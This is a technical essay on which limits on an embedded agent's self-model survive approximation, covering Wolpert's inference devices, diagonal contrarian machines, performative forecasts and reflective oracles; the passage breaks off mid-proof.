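# Which limits on self-modeling survive approximation and abstraction

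## Self-models and what it means for a limit to survive

A self-model is whatever an agent uses to predict or describe its own states or behavior. A chess program that estimates how long its next search will take has one, and so does a person who keeps no biscuits in the house because they know they would eat them. An embedded agent is physically part of the world it reasons about, so a complete model of that world would have to include the agent and the model inside it. Several theorems and philosophical arguments lead to the conclusion that no agent can have an exact self-model of this kind. But every actual agent's self-model has been rough, incomplete or only probably right, and these results leave open how much an agent can do with one like that.

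*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what is peculiar about embedded agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside her world. She has no controller, and which action she takes is just another fact about that world. She is made of the same material as everything around her and can change her own workings. She is also smaller than the world, so she can't store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it.

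Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. The standard formal version of him is AIXI, an idealized learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be facing and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself isn't computable, so it never appears among the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true world lies outside the class that the first one considers. Theorems that assume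 the true world is in that class then no longer apply.

### Four exact limits

The simplest limit is size. As Demski and Garrabrant put it in *Embedded World-Models*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Suppose an agent consists of ten on-off switches and the rest of its world is one more switch. The agent has 1,024 possible states and the whole has 2,048, so however the agent uses its switches to record the state of the whole, at least two states of the whole must share a record. Breuer (1995), in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, proved more generally that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), the classical result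 holds because, as in the switch example, the part has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. Adding a component to monitor the rest doesn't help, since the new component becomes part of the system to be described. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove that no such addition yields a complete self-representation.

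Contradiction is a different sort of obstacle. The same essay describes someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the construction crew looks at the map and builds the road to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate, however large the sheet of paper. The simplest version is the contrarian machine, which reads a prediction of its own next output and outputs the other bit. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, constructs one against any computable predictor. At every step, the machine runs the predictor on the outputs so far and emits the opposite of what it predicts. Its program is longer than the predictor's by only a fixed amount. Proofs of this type, called diagonal arguments, construct a case that consults a predictor about itself and does the opposite. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives limits on prediction by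 devices inside the universe, and these limits hold whatever the laws of physics are.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a contrarian machine with a single photon. The controller runs a predictor on a full description of the experiment to find which of two detectors should click, then steers the photon to the other one. The photon has to stay in flight until the predictor has finished and the controller has reacted, which may require a delay line. The contradiction depends on a prediction loop, a causal path by which a prediction affects the predicted event before that event is final. It doesn't arise if the controller only logs the prediction or saves it for a later run.

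Speed limits prediction even when nothing reacts to the forecast. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its present color and those of its two neighbors. The rule fits on one line, yet there seems to be no way to find the pattern at step 1,000 except by working through the 999 steps before it. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, formally defined this property, counting a computation as step-by-step even if it only passes through results closely related to the intermediate ones. They proved that an irreducible process has no computation faster than its own simulation. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, listed several candidates but called the existence of even one irreducible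 function an open problem.

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) shows that any general method for predicting what an arbitrary decision-maker will decide within T steps must, for some decisions, take more than T steps itself. Otherwise one could build a contrarian machine that runs the method on itself in time and then does the opposite. The theorem applies to methods that must work for every decision-maker, so it doesn't show that any particular one is hard to predict.

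The remaining limit concerns discrimination between nearby states, and it comes from philosophy. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, reconstructs an argument by Timothy Williamson about someone who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, feels hot by noon, and attends all morning to whether they feel cold. A condition is luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that they are. If feeling cold is luminous, this person knows they feel cold at every millisecond at which they do. But knowledge also seems to require a margin for error, meaning that a case must be some distance from the borderline before anyone can know which side it is on. So if the person knows at one millisecond that they feel cold, they must still feel cold at the next. Repeating this reasoning for every millisecond from dawn, 21.6 million times if the morning lasts six hours, leads to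 the conclusion that the person feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fact that they feel hot by then.

Williamson escapes the absurdity by rejecting luminosity, while his critics mostly reject the margin-for-error premise. Srinivasan defends the premise, but the defense depends on an empirical assumption about how human beliefs carry over between very similar cases. This limit is therefore less secure than the theorems about size and contradiction.

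### Five ways of asking for less

These limits rule out a very strong form of self-modeling, but an agent can settle for a weaker one. A delivery robot, for example, has to know something about itself to plan its day.

The robot can use probabilities, such as forecasting a left turn at the next junction with probability 0.7 instead of predicting simply left or right. Such forecasts are calibrated if the robot turns left on about 70 percent of the occasions when its forecast is 0.7. It can also use a coarse-grained description, which replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only some large-scale features, such as "battery low" in place of the charge in every cell. Or it can use a partial description, which is exact about some things and leaves out the rest. For example, the robot might work from a perfect copy of its own source code but have no record of what its memory currently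 holds. Working from such a copy is possible because Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computability, guarantees that a program can operate on its own complete text.

The robot can also model its policy instead of its state. Very different circuits can implement the same policy, and Lloyd observes that simulating a decision process typically takes less computation than simulating the whole organism making the decision. Such a model omits anything inside the robot that never shows in its actions.

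Finally, it can settle for being right in the limit. Under Legg's definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody knows when that has happened. Similarly, a quantity is limit-computable if some computation converges to it, even if the computation never indicates how close it is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) constructs a limit-computable self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. An agent can combine these concessions, for instance by assigning probabilities to coarse labels for what it will do next week.

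### The test

We can test whether a limit survives by restating it with a permitted error or a restricted set of questions. The limit may vanish. For example, an agent with ten switches that only needs to know whether the outside switch is on can store the answer in one switch, so the counting argument no longer applies, though something else might still keep the agent from finding out. The limit may instead shrink to a measurable remainder, such as bits of surprise per step, extra steps of computation, or the width of the band around a borderline where knowledge fails.

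Or it may return in another form. No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, so suppose one asks only about sequences that some program of at most n bits can generate. Legg proves that predictors for this smaller task exist for every n, and also that each of them is itself at least about n bits long, give or take a constant. The contradiction has turned into a demand for size. (Whether self-reference and limited size are separate problems at all is a point on which two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Abram Demski, disagree.)

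The test is easy to pass trivially, because a self-model that answers no questions violates no theorem. A restriction is therefore interesting only if it keeps questions whose answers the agent can use, such as which action it will take tomorrow.

### The contrarian machine with numbers

If the contrarian machine runs for 100 steps, yes-or-no forecasts are wrong all 100 times. Requiring correctness only in the limit doesn't help, because the mistakes never stop. Whether random guessing helps depends on what the machine can read. In the version that Wani and colleagues describe, it reads the bit that the forecaster actually produced, so a random guess is also wrong every time. If it can read only the forecaster's program and not the result of the forecaster's coin flip, a fair random guess is right half the time.

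Now suppose the forecast is a probability q that the next output is 1, and the machine is a milder contrarian that outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. A forecast of 0.9 then makes a 1 only 10 percent likely, but a forecast of 1/2 makes the output a fair coin flip, so the forecast is correct. It is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after the world has reacted to it, and over a long run it is calibrated. Surprise at an outcome with forecast probability p is usually measured as log₂(1/p) bits, so a forecast of 1/2 gives exactly one bit of surprise per flip, or 100 bits over 100 flips. No other forecast does better against this machine. A forecast of 0.9 averages about 3 bits per step, and it would average about 1.74 even against an ordinary fair coin, which doesn't respond to the forecast. Randomizing removes the contradiction but leaves the uncertainty. Reflective oracles, which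 answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, use the same remedy, randomizing where a definite answer would contradict itself.

The remedy works only if the machine randomizes, and a stricter contrarian can be deterministic. Legg describes one that works out which bit the forecaster considers less likely and outputs that bit. The version in Suwandi (2026), *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, computes the forecast only to within 1/8, so it doesn't have to decide whether two computable real numbers are exactly equal. It outputs 1 if its estimate of the probability of a 1 is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The forecaster therefore never gives the actual bit a probability above 5/8, and loses at least log₂(8/5) bits per step, which is about 0.68, or about 68 bits over the run.

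A forecaster that always predicts 1/2 loses one bit per step against this machine, just as it would with the coin. But it isn't calibrated, because the machine outputs 1 every time if its estimate is exact. An observer whom the machine doesn't consult could predict all of those 1s, but nobody could predict every toss of the coin. A loss of one bit per step can therefore come from chance that everyone faces or from an error that affects only the forecaster the machine consults.

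## The view that no part of the world can fully infer itself

The physicist David Wolpert argues that no forecaster could predict everything, even in a world without contrarian machines. In his view, the limit arises simply because whoever gives an answer is part of the world the answer is about. It holds whatever the laws of physics are and however fast the computer is.

### Inference devices

Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Any fact about the universe is then a function on U. For example, the function "weather" takes a history and returns whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. An inference device is a pair of such functions, X and Y. The setup function, X, gives how the device starts out, including the question it is asked. The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer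 must occur in at least one history. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues that observation, prediction, memory and control all have this structure.

To infer a quantity, a device must be able to answer every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?" More exactly, a device infers Γ if for each possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history where X = x, the conclusion Y is 1 if Γ = γ and −1 if not. Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. With the weather filled in, it looks like this:

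| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

Setup 1 guarantees a correct answer to "Is it cloudy?" and setup 2 guarantees a correct answer to "Is it clear?", so this device infers the weather. The definition is generous because it counts setup 2, even though with that setup the device always answers no and is right only because the sky happens to be cloudy in that history.

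Even by this generous standard, every device fails to infer its own conclusion. Take Γ = Y and ask, "Is your answer no?" The correct answer is yes exactly when the device answers no, so a correct answer would require Y = −Y. Since Y is either 1 or −1, no history satisfies this equation, and no setup can guarantee a right answer. That is the whole proof. (The photon experiment that Wani and colleagues propose is a physical version of it.)

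Wolpert aims the result at Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knows the position of everything and all the forces of nature, and can therefore calculate the future. Suppose Laplace himself has to answer a yes-or-no question at 11 o'clock in a deterministic universe. The laws of physics carry all the possible 11 o'clock states in which he answers yes forward to a set of noon states. The question is whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If he answers yes, it will be inside, and if he answers no, it will be outside, so he is wrong either way. Giving him the correct answer on a slip of paper wouldn't help, because that answer is correct only if he then gives the opposite one.

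The argument doesn't depend on how Laplace gets his answer, so it holds even if he has unlimited time or a machine that can compute things no ordinary computer can. It also doesn't depend on chaos, where small errors grow, and three possible histories are enough for the contradiction. Wolpert points out that the same proof applies when the answer comes after the event, so it limits memory as well as forecasting.

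A second output helps a little. If the device has two lamps, one for each of two answers, the second lamp can correctly report that the first is off, but it can't reliably report whether it is off itself. Wolpert makes a similar point about Laplace hiring a team of assistants, each an expert on the questions the others can't answer. The team is itself an inference device, so there is some quantity it can't infer.

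### Two devices that try to infer each other

The uninferable quantity is the device's own answer reversed, which seems as artificial as the sentence "This sentence is false," so an obvious objection is that nobody wants to know it. Wolpert replies with a second theorem, that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so that configuring one never restricts the setup of the other.

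To see why, suppose that Bob and Alice could infer each other. Bob has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Alice's answer yes?", so under it his answer always matches hers. Alice has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Bob's answer no?", so under it her answer is always the opposite of his. Because Bob and Alice are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where their answers would have to both match and differ, which is a contradiction.

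Wolpert grants that his first theorem needs a target made to fit the device. His second theorem also covers devices that, like Alice, weren't designed to thwart Bob. It shows that Bob can't infer the conclusions of any device that is distinguishable from him and can infer him. For example, if a psychologist can infer Bob's answers without fail, Bob can't do the same for hers. In a group whose members are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest.

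This answers the charge of artificiality, but the theorem's scope is limited. It applies to Bob only if someone can infer him infallibly, and it does not stop him from inferring the weather, the psychologist's age and much else. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity, some device infers it. He concedes that his limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually care about particular quantities rather than all of them.

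### What probabilities change

Both theorems concern whether a device is guaranteed to answer correctly. Wolpert also measures how often a device is right without that guarantee, by giving each history a probability. For each question, he calculates the probability of a right answer minus the probability of a wrong one, using the setup that makes this difference largest. He calls the average over the questions covariance accuracy. It is 1 for a device that infers the quantity exactly and 0 for one that tosses a coin.

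The first theorem still holds in full by this measure. A device is always right when asked "Is your answer yes?", which scores 1, and always wrong when asked "Is your answer no?", which scores −1. The average is 0 whatever the probabilities of the histories are, so a device infers its own conclusion no better than chance.

The second theorem puts almost no limit on approximate inference. In Wolpert's example, each device has two settings. With one choice of probabilities, both devices are in their first setting and their answers agree in 94 percent of cases. In the other 6 percent, at least one device is in its second setting and their answers differ. A device in its first setting can therefore answer "Is the other's answer yes?" correctly about 98 percent of the time, and in its second setting it can always answer "Is the other's answer no?" correctly. Each infers the other with an accuracy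 of about 0.98. The devices are distinguishable because every combination of settings sometimes occurs, but the combinations that cause errors are rare. Making them rarer brings both accuracies arbitrarily close to 1.

A substantial limit returns if the settings are statistically independent. Wolpert proves that when each device is in each of its two settings half the time, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2, for instance, if each answers one question about the other perfectly and guesses on the remaining one, which makes each right 75 percent of the time on average. The theorem puts an upper bound on the product of accuracies, although Wolpert's introduction describes it as a result about "products of probabilities of error". He compares its form to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

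The upper bound on mutual inference rises when the devices' settings are unequally likely. Wolpert's general formula gives the bound as the probability of the first device's more common setting times the probability of the second's. If each device is in the same setting 90 percent of the time, the bound is 0.81. The limit is therefore severe only when it is hard to predict which question each device is set to answer.

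Allowing errors can also remove a guarantee that holds for perfect inference. In Wolpert's sense, one device emulates another if it can force any setup on the other and correctly answer either question about the resulting conclusion. If the emulated device always infers the weather correctly, so does the emulator. But Wolpert constructs a case in which the emulated device's accuracy is arbitrarily close to 1 and the emulator's is 0, because the emulation works only in the rare histories where the emulated device does badly.

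All these devices still answer yes or no, and the probabilities describe how often they are right. Wolpert mentions devices that would report probabilities themselves, for example by answering whether an event has a particular probability, but leaves them for later work. His theorems therefore don't rule out a well-calibrated forecaster that gives its own next answer a probability of 1/2.

### Room for a self-description

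Wolpert also considers devices that keep a record of the question they are answering. Suppose such a device can be set to any of ten questions, each with two possible answers. That makes 20 combinations of question and answer, and for each one we can ask whether the device is set to that question and giving that answer. The device has only ten settings, so it can't even be set to all 20 of these questions about itself. This limit goes away if the questions are only about the device's answer, and not about which question it is set to.

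Breuer's theorem, in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements*, also concerns an observer's lack of room to represent the whole system. It assumes that the observer is only part of the system it is measuring and that what it knows about the system must be reflected in its own state. One consequence is that an observer can't measure the quantum correlations between itself and an outside system. The theorem concerns present states, so it doesn't prevent an observer from finding out later what state it was in.

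For an observer that settles for a rough description, Breuer's limit becomes a limit on how much it can learn. If the observer is made of ten switches and belongs to a system of 110 switches, its record can sort the system's states into at most 1,024 groups. When all the states are equally likely, at least 100 of the 110 bits remain unknown on average.

*Undecidable classical properties of observers* uses a diagonal argument to reach a conclusion close to Breuer's. According to the paper, real observers can make perfect observations of many properties with a high probability of success, but they can't observe whether a given observation was perfect. A second observer can check the first, but then has the same problem with its own observations.

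Some limits of this kind do depend on physics. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study observers in a deterministic toy world of classical particles. The observer is made of particles and interacts with another particle to learn that particle's position and momentum. The observer's record may consist of its complete state or only half of it, such as the positions without the momenta. The observer may also know the starting state of its measuring apparatus completely, partly or not at all.

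An observer whose record is its complete state can always learn both values as they were before the measurement by swapping states with the particle. But the swap replaces the particle's state, so anyone who repeats the measurement straight afterwards learns nothing about the original. If measurements in this world have to be repeatable, what an observer can learn depends on how much it already knows about its apparatus, and no longer on whether its record is complete. With full knowledge of the apparatus it can learn everything about the particle, with partial knowledge at most half, and with no knowledge nothing. These results concern knowledge of outside objects, however, and Gonda and colleagues contrast them with Wolpert's, which hold under any laws.

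### Self-models learned from observation

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin draw the broader conclusion that "self-representation can at best be heuristic". On this view, a system can have useful rules of thumb about itself, but it can't make them complete or test them by observation.

The theorem concerns a finite system and its environment. The two are not entangled, meaning that each has its own quantum state, and all information passing between them crosses a boundary that holds a fixed number of bits. To get a meaningful measurement from those bits, the system needs a standard of comparison, as a measurement of length needs a ruler. This standard, which physicists call a quantum reference frame, must be physically present in the system. According to the theorem, a system can't use such a standard to find out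 how big the standard is or what output it gives for every possible input. The system also can't find out these things about its other standards, and no component of the system can find them out about another component.

The proof is a counting argument. Implementing a standard that reads m bits takes more than m two-valued parts. In the simplest design, the number of parts grows as m² log₂ m, which is 192 when m is 8. A standard that reads eight bits can't inspect all 192 parts, so it can't count them.

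This step is weaker than it looks. The argument excludes counting the parts by direct inspection, but an engineer could still write the number 192 into the system's memory, where it would fit into eight bits. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin allow for this, since they say that systems can have and use models of themselves. They deny that a system can build or check such a model from its own observations.

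For classical systems, they obtain the same result from an older theorem by Edward Moore about black boxes, which shows that no finite series of tests can establish what function a box computes. A different box could pass the same tests and then behave differently on the next one. Having one's own source code doesn't fully solve the problem, because by Rice's theorem no general procedure can work out from the text of an arbitrary program what function it computes.

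But both theorems are about the complete function. Suppose a delivery robot forecasts 1,000 of its own turns and gets 30 wrong. It has good evidence that its error rate on similar routes is around 3 percent, and Moore's theorem doesn't rule that out. So the claim that systems can't test their self-models is too strong, unless testing a model means establishing that it is right about every possible input.

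Fields, Glazebrook and Levin describe how a heuristic self-model can be useful despite being rough. Their main human example is the story people tell when asked to describe themselves. People put this story together after the fact, leave out most of what goes on inside them, and partly invent it. Such models still help an organism tell which parts of the world it can control directly and whether it or something else caused an event. A perfect model, they argue, would defeat its purpose, because prediction error could fall to zero only if the system and its environment became entangled, and then the system would no longer have a separate state to model.

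### How long one's own predictions will last

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a claim about a more practical kind of self-knowledge. It is that an agent can't compute how long its own predictions will stay within a given tolerance. The agent consists of a reasoner, a predictor and an internal model, and its environment is deterministic but chaotic, so that small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the growth rate is λ and the tolerance is δ, predictions fail after a time

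T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)),

where C is a constant. This formula comes from the preprint itself, and an agent that knows the constants can simply work it out. With C equal to 1, an error that starts at one millionth and doubles at every step will exceed a tolerance of one hundredth after about 13 steps.

Ganguly argues in a proof sketch that to find the exact horizon, the reasoner has to check for every time and every starting state whether the error is still within the tolerance. He relates this task to the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can solve. He then uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, to argue that the reasoner can't fully verify its own simulations.

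The sketch doesn't support the claim. To use the halting problem, Ganguly would have to show that anyone who could compute the horizon could also decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and he doesn't show this. His formula also weakens his argument, because it limits how many steps need checking. If the predictions are certain to have failed by step 14, only 13 steps need checking, though checking them for every starting state may be laborious. The appeal to Gödel has a similar gap, because a reasoner that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove a bound on the error of a simulation.

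The weaker claim that no single program can find the horizon of every environment from its description could well be true, because some chaotic environments might have arbitrary computations hidden in them. But an outside observer would face the same difficulty, so this limit would not be particular to self-knowledge. An agent that needs only an estimate can look up how long its earlier forecasts stayed within tolerance.

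## The view that randomized predictions remove the contradiction

Wolpert's theorems are about devices that answer yes or no. Other researchers attribute the contradiction to this demand for a definite answer. They argue that a consistent prediction always exists if the prediction can be a probability or if the predictor can randomize. Economists developed the first version of this view in the 1950s, for forecasts whose publication changes the outcome.

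### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could never make economic forecasting possible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would influence the economy and so invalidate itself.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani answered by separating private predictions, which do not influence events, from public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction can still come true, using the market price of a commodity as their example. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the expected winner or the underdog.

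Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some supporters stay home when victory looks safe, so the candidate loses a quarter of a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 percent. If a pollster publishes 60 percent, the candidate gets 57.5 percent and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 58 percent lowers the candidate's share by two points, to 58 percent, so that forecast is correct, though it would have been wrong if unpublished.

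In general, let R(x) be the vote share that results from publishing the forecast x. The pollster needs a fixed point, an x for which R(x) = x. Simon showed with a drawing why there must be one if R is continuous. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom, the result up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The graph of R starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. An unbroken curve inside the square can't get from one edge to the other without touching the diagonal.

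The pencil has to stay on the paper because the argument assumes that R is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. With more than two candidates, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For three candidates, that set is the triangle of all possible ways to divide the vote.

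There can be several fixed points. If voters tend to back the expected winner, forecasts of 30, 50 and 70 percent might each come true if published, so a pollster who picks one of them helps decide the election.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are the same as those of private prediction. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that their forecaster has to know an enormous amount, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the voters in the example only half believe the pollster and so react half as strongly, the forecast that comes true is about 58.9 percent instead of 58.

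A statistically correct public prediction may also not exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

No real electorate reacts continuously, since votes come in whole numbers. This hardly matters if voters change their minds at different forecasts. With a million voters who switch one at a time, the graph of R is a staircase with steps of one millionth, and some forecast is wrong by at most one step. The smallest possible error can be much larger if many voters switch at the same point, for example when the forecast passes 50 percent.

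### When the reaction jumps

Probabilities alone don't help with a large jump, like the one in Legg's deterministic contrarian. Suppose a machine acts exactly when its forecast chance of acting, q, is below 1/2. Its actual chance of acting is then 1 if q is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 1/2.

The milder contrarian's reaction, 1 − q, falls steadily as q rises and equals q at 1/2, whereas the threshold machine's reaction jumps from 1 to 0 there and so never equals q.

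We can restore the fixed point by letting the machine act with any probability from 0 to 1 when the forecast is exactly 1/2. In Simon's square, this fills the drop in the graph with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2. A forecast of 1/2 is then correct, as long as the machine acts half the time.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers this case. It extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that permit a set of results at each point instead of a single result. Each set must be nonempty and convex, and the graph must be closed, meaning that any limit of permitted results is also permitted. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own set of permitted results.

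But the threshold machine does nothing at exactly 1/2, so it doesn't supply the randomness the theorem requires. That randomness has to come from somewhere else, possibly from the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.49 half the time and 0.51 half the time. The machine acts when it reads 0.49 and doesn't act when it reads 0.51, so it acts half the time, which matches the average forecast.

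In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) generalizes this trick. Each test weights a forecaster's errors according to the forecast, and the forecaster passes if the weighted errors average out to nearly zero. For any finite collection of tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, Perdomo shows how to find a randomized forecaster that passes them all, no matter how abruptly the outcome reacts to the forecast.

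In the example, a test that weights each error by the forecast gives an average of about −0.005, which approaches zero as the two forecasts move closer to 1/2. A test that counts only the errors on forecasts below 1/2 gives an average of 0.255, which stays above 0.25 as the forecasts converge, because the machine acts every time it reads such a forecast. Randomizing therefore satisfies only an observer who can't sharply distinguish 0.49 from 0.51.

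The 1954 proofs established that a correct forecast exists but gave no way to find it. Perdomo starts from a known type of algorithm that keeps its forecasts calibrated even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The forecaster runs this algorithm for n rounds, then makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from the n rules the algorithm used. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The forecaster never needs to know R, which answers much of Palacio-Vera's objection, but does need n practice rounds in which people react in the same way.

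A forecast can be correct and still give no information about the outcome. Perdomo constructs a case in which a forecaster passes every test but explains none of the variation in outcomes. As a simpler example, if a machine acts with exactly the probability forecast for it, forecasts of 1/2 and 1 are both correct, but the first leaves its action as uncertain as a coin flip and the second leaves no uncertainty.

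A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may also score better by giving an incorrect forecast. Suppose forecasting an event with probability q makes its actual probability 0.1 + 0.8q. The only correct forecast is 0.5, and its mean squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 1 is too high, because the event then has a probability of 0.9, but its mean squared error is only 0.1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which an honest forecast scores best when forecasts don't affect the outcome. So a system trained to predict itself accurately won't necessarily settle on a correct self-prediction.

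### Reflective oracles

The randomness can also come from whatever answers the machine's queries. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) develops this idea for programs that reason about one another. Its motivating example is matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and a copy of each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation finishes. If each could somehow predict the other's choice, whichever player was about to lose would switch.

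More computing power of the usual kind doesn't solve this problem. A halting oracle can determine whether any ordinary program will stop, but in general it can't predict programs that consult the oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same difficulty for an ideal predictor that has to do nearly as well as every hypothesis in some class. Giving the predictor a deterministic oracle also gives the hypotheses one, and the best predictor for this larger class can't be computed with that oracle. A stronger oracle could compute it, but the class of hypotheses would grow again.

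A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each query has three parts: a machine T, which may toss coins and call the oracle, a history x that T receives as input, and a rational threshold p between 0 and 1. The query asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

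- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

Both probabilities are for T running with this same oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with behavior they help cause. If neither condition applies, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Each call uses fresh randomness, even if the question is repeated.

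Suppose T always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle always answers yes if the threshold is 0.6 and no if it is 0.8. It may randomize only at exactly 0.7. A program can therefore find the probability by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries narrow the interval to a width of about one thousandth.

Some machines don't always halt. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The two conditions require the oracle to answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. Between those values, Leike and colleagues place no constraint on its answer.

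The current definition, from Wyeth and colleagues' *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, is stricter. It requires a single cutoff for each machine and history, which in this example must lie somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle always answers yes below the cutoff and no above it, and may randomize only at the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.4, the oracle in effect treats T as a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, in the same way for every program that asks about T.

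The stricter definition also works for machines with more than two possible outputs. Suppose a delivery robot's program turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.2, goes straight with probability 0.1, and otherwise never halts. The oracle has one cutoff for each action. If we could set each cutoff separately, we might add the missing 0.2 to all three probabilities, making them sum to more than 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require the cutoffs to sum to exactly 1, as 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 do.

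They also assign types to symbols, so that a program that chooses actions gets probabilities over actions and a program that simulates the environment gets probabilities over observations. Separate oracles for the two types wouldn't be enough, because each would have to answer questions about programs that use the other.

### The contrarian machine's answer

The contrarian machine queries a reflective oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The machine can refer to itself in the query because a program can always obtain its own source code.

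Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition requires the oracle always to answer yes, which would make a equal to 1. If a is greater than 1/2, the machine outputs 0 more than half the time, so the second condition requires the oracle always to answer no, which would make a equal to 0. Both cases are impossible. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this question with probability 1/2, in which case the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither condition applies.

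The coin's bias depends on the threshold. If the machine queries the oracle about a threshold of 0.9 instead and again does the opposite of the answer, the same reasoning shows that the oracle has to answer yes 10 percent of the time. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 0.9, which equals the threshold.

If a machine does what the oracle predicts, more than one answer can be consistent. Suppose it queries the oracle on whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The definition allows the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin. As with bandwagon forecasts, consistency doesn't determine which prediction to make. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different predictions for the same program.

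### Why a reflective oracle exists

A coin toss removes the contradiction for one contrarian machine, but there are infinitely many machines, and changing the answer to a question about one can change how others behave. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that all the answers can be consistent at once.

The proof starts with two infinite tables. The first lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query, and the second lists a probability of outputting 1 for each machine. Tables filled in arbitrarily will usually be inconsistent, so the proof introduces a rule for revising them.

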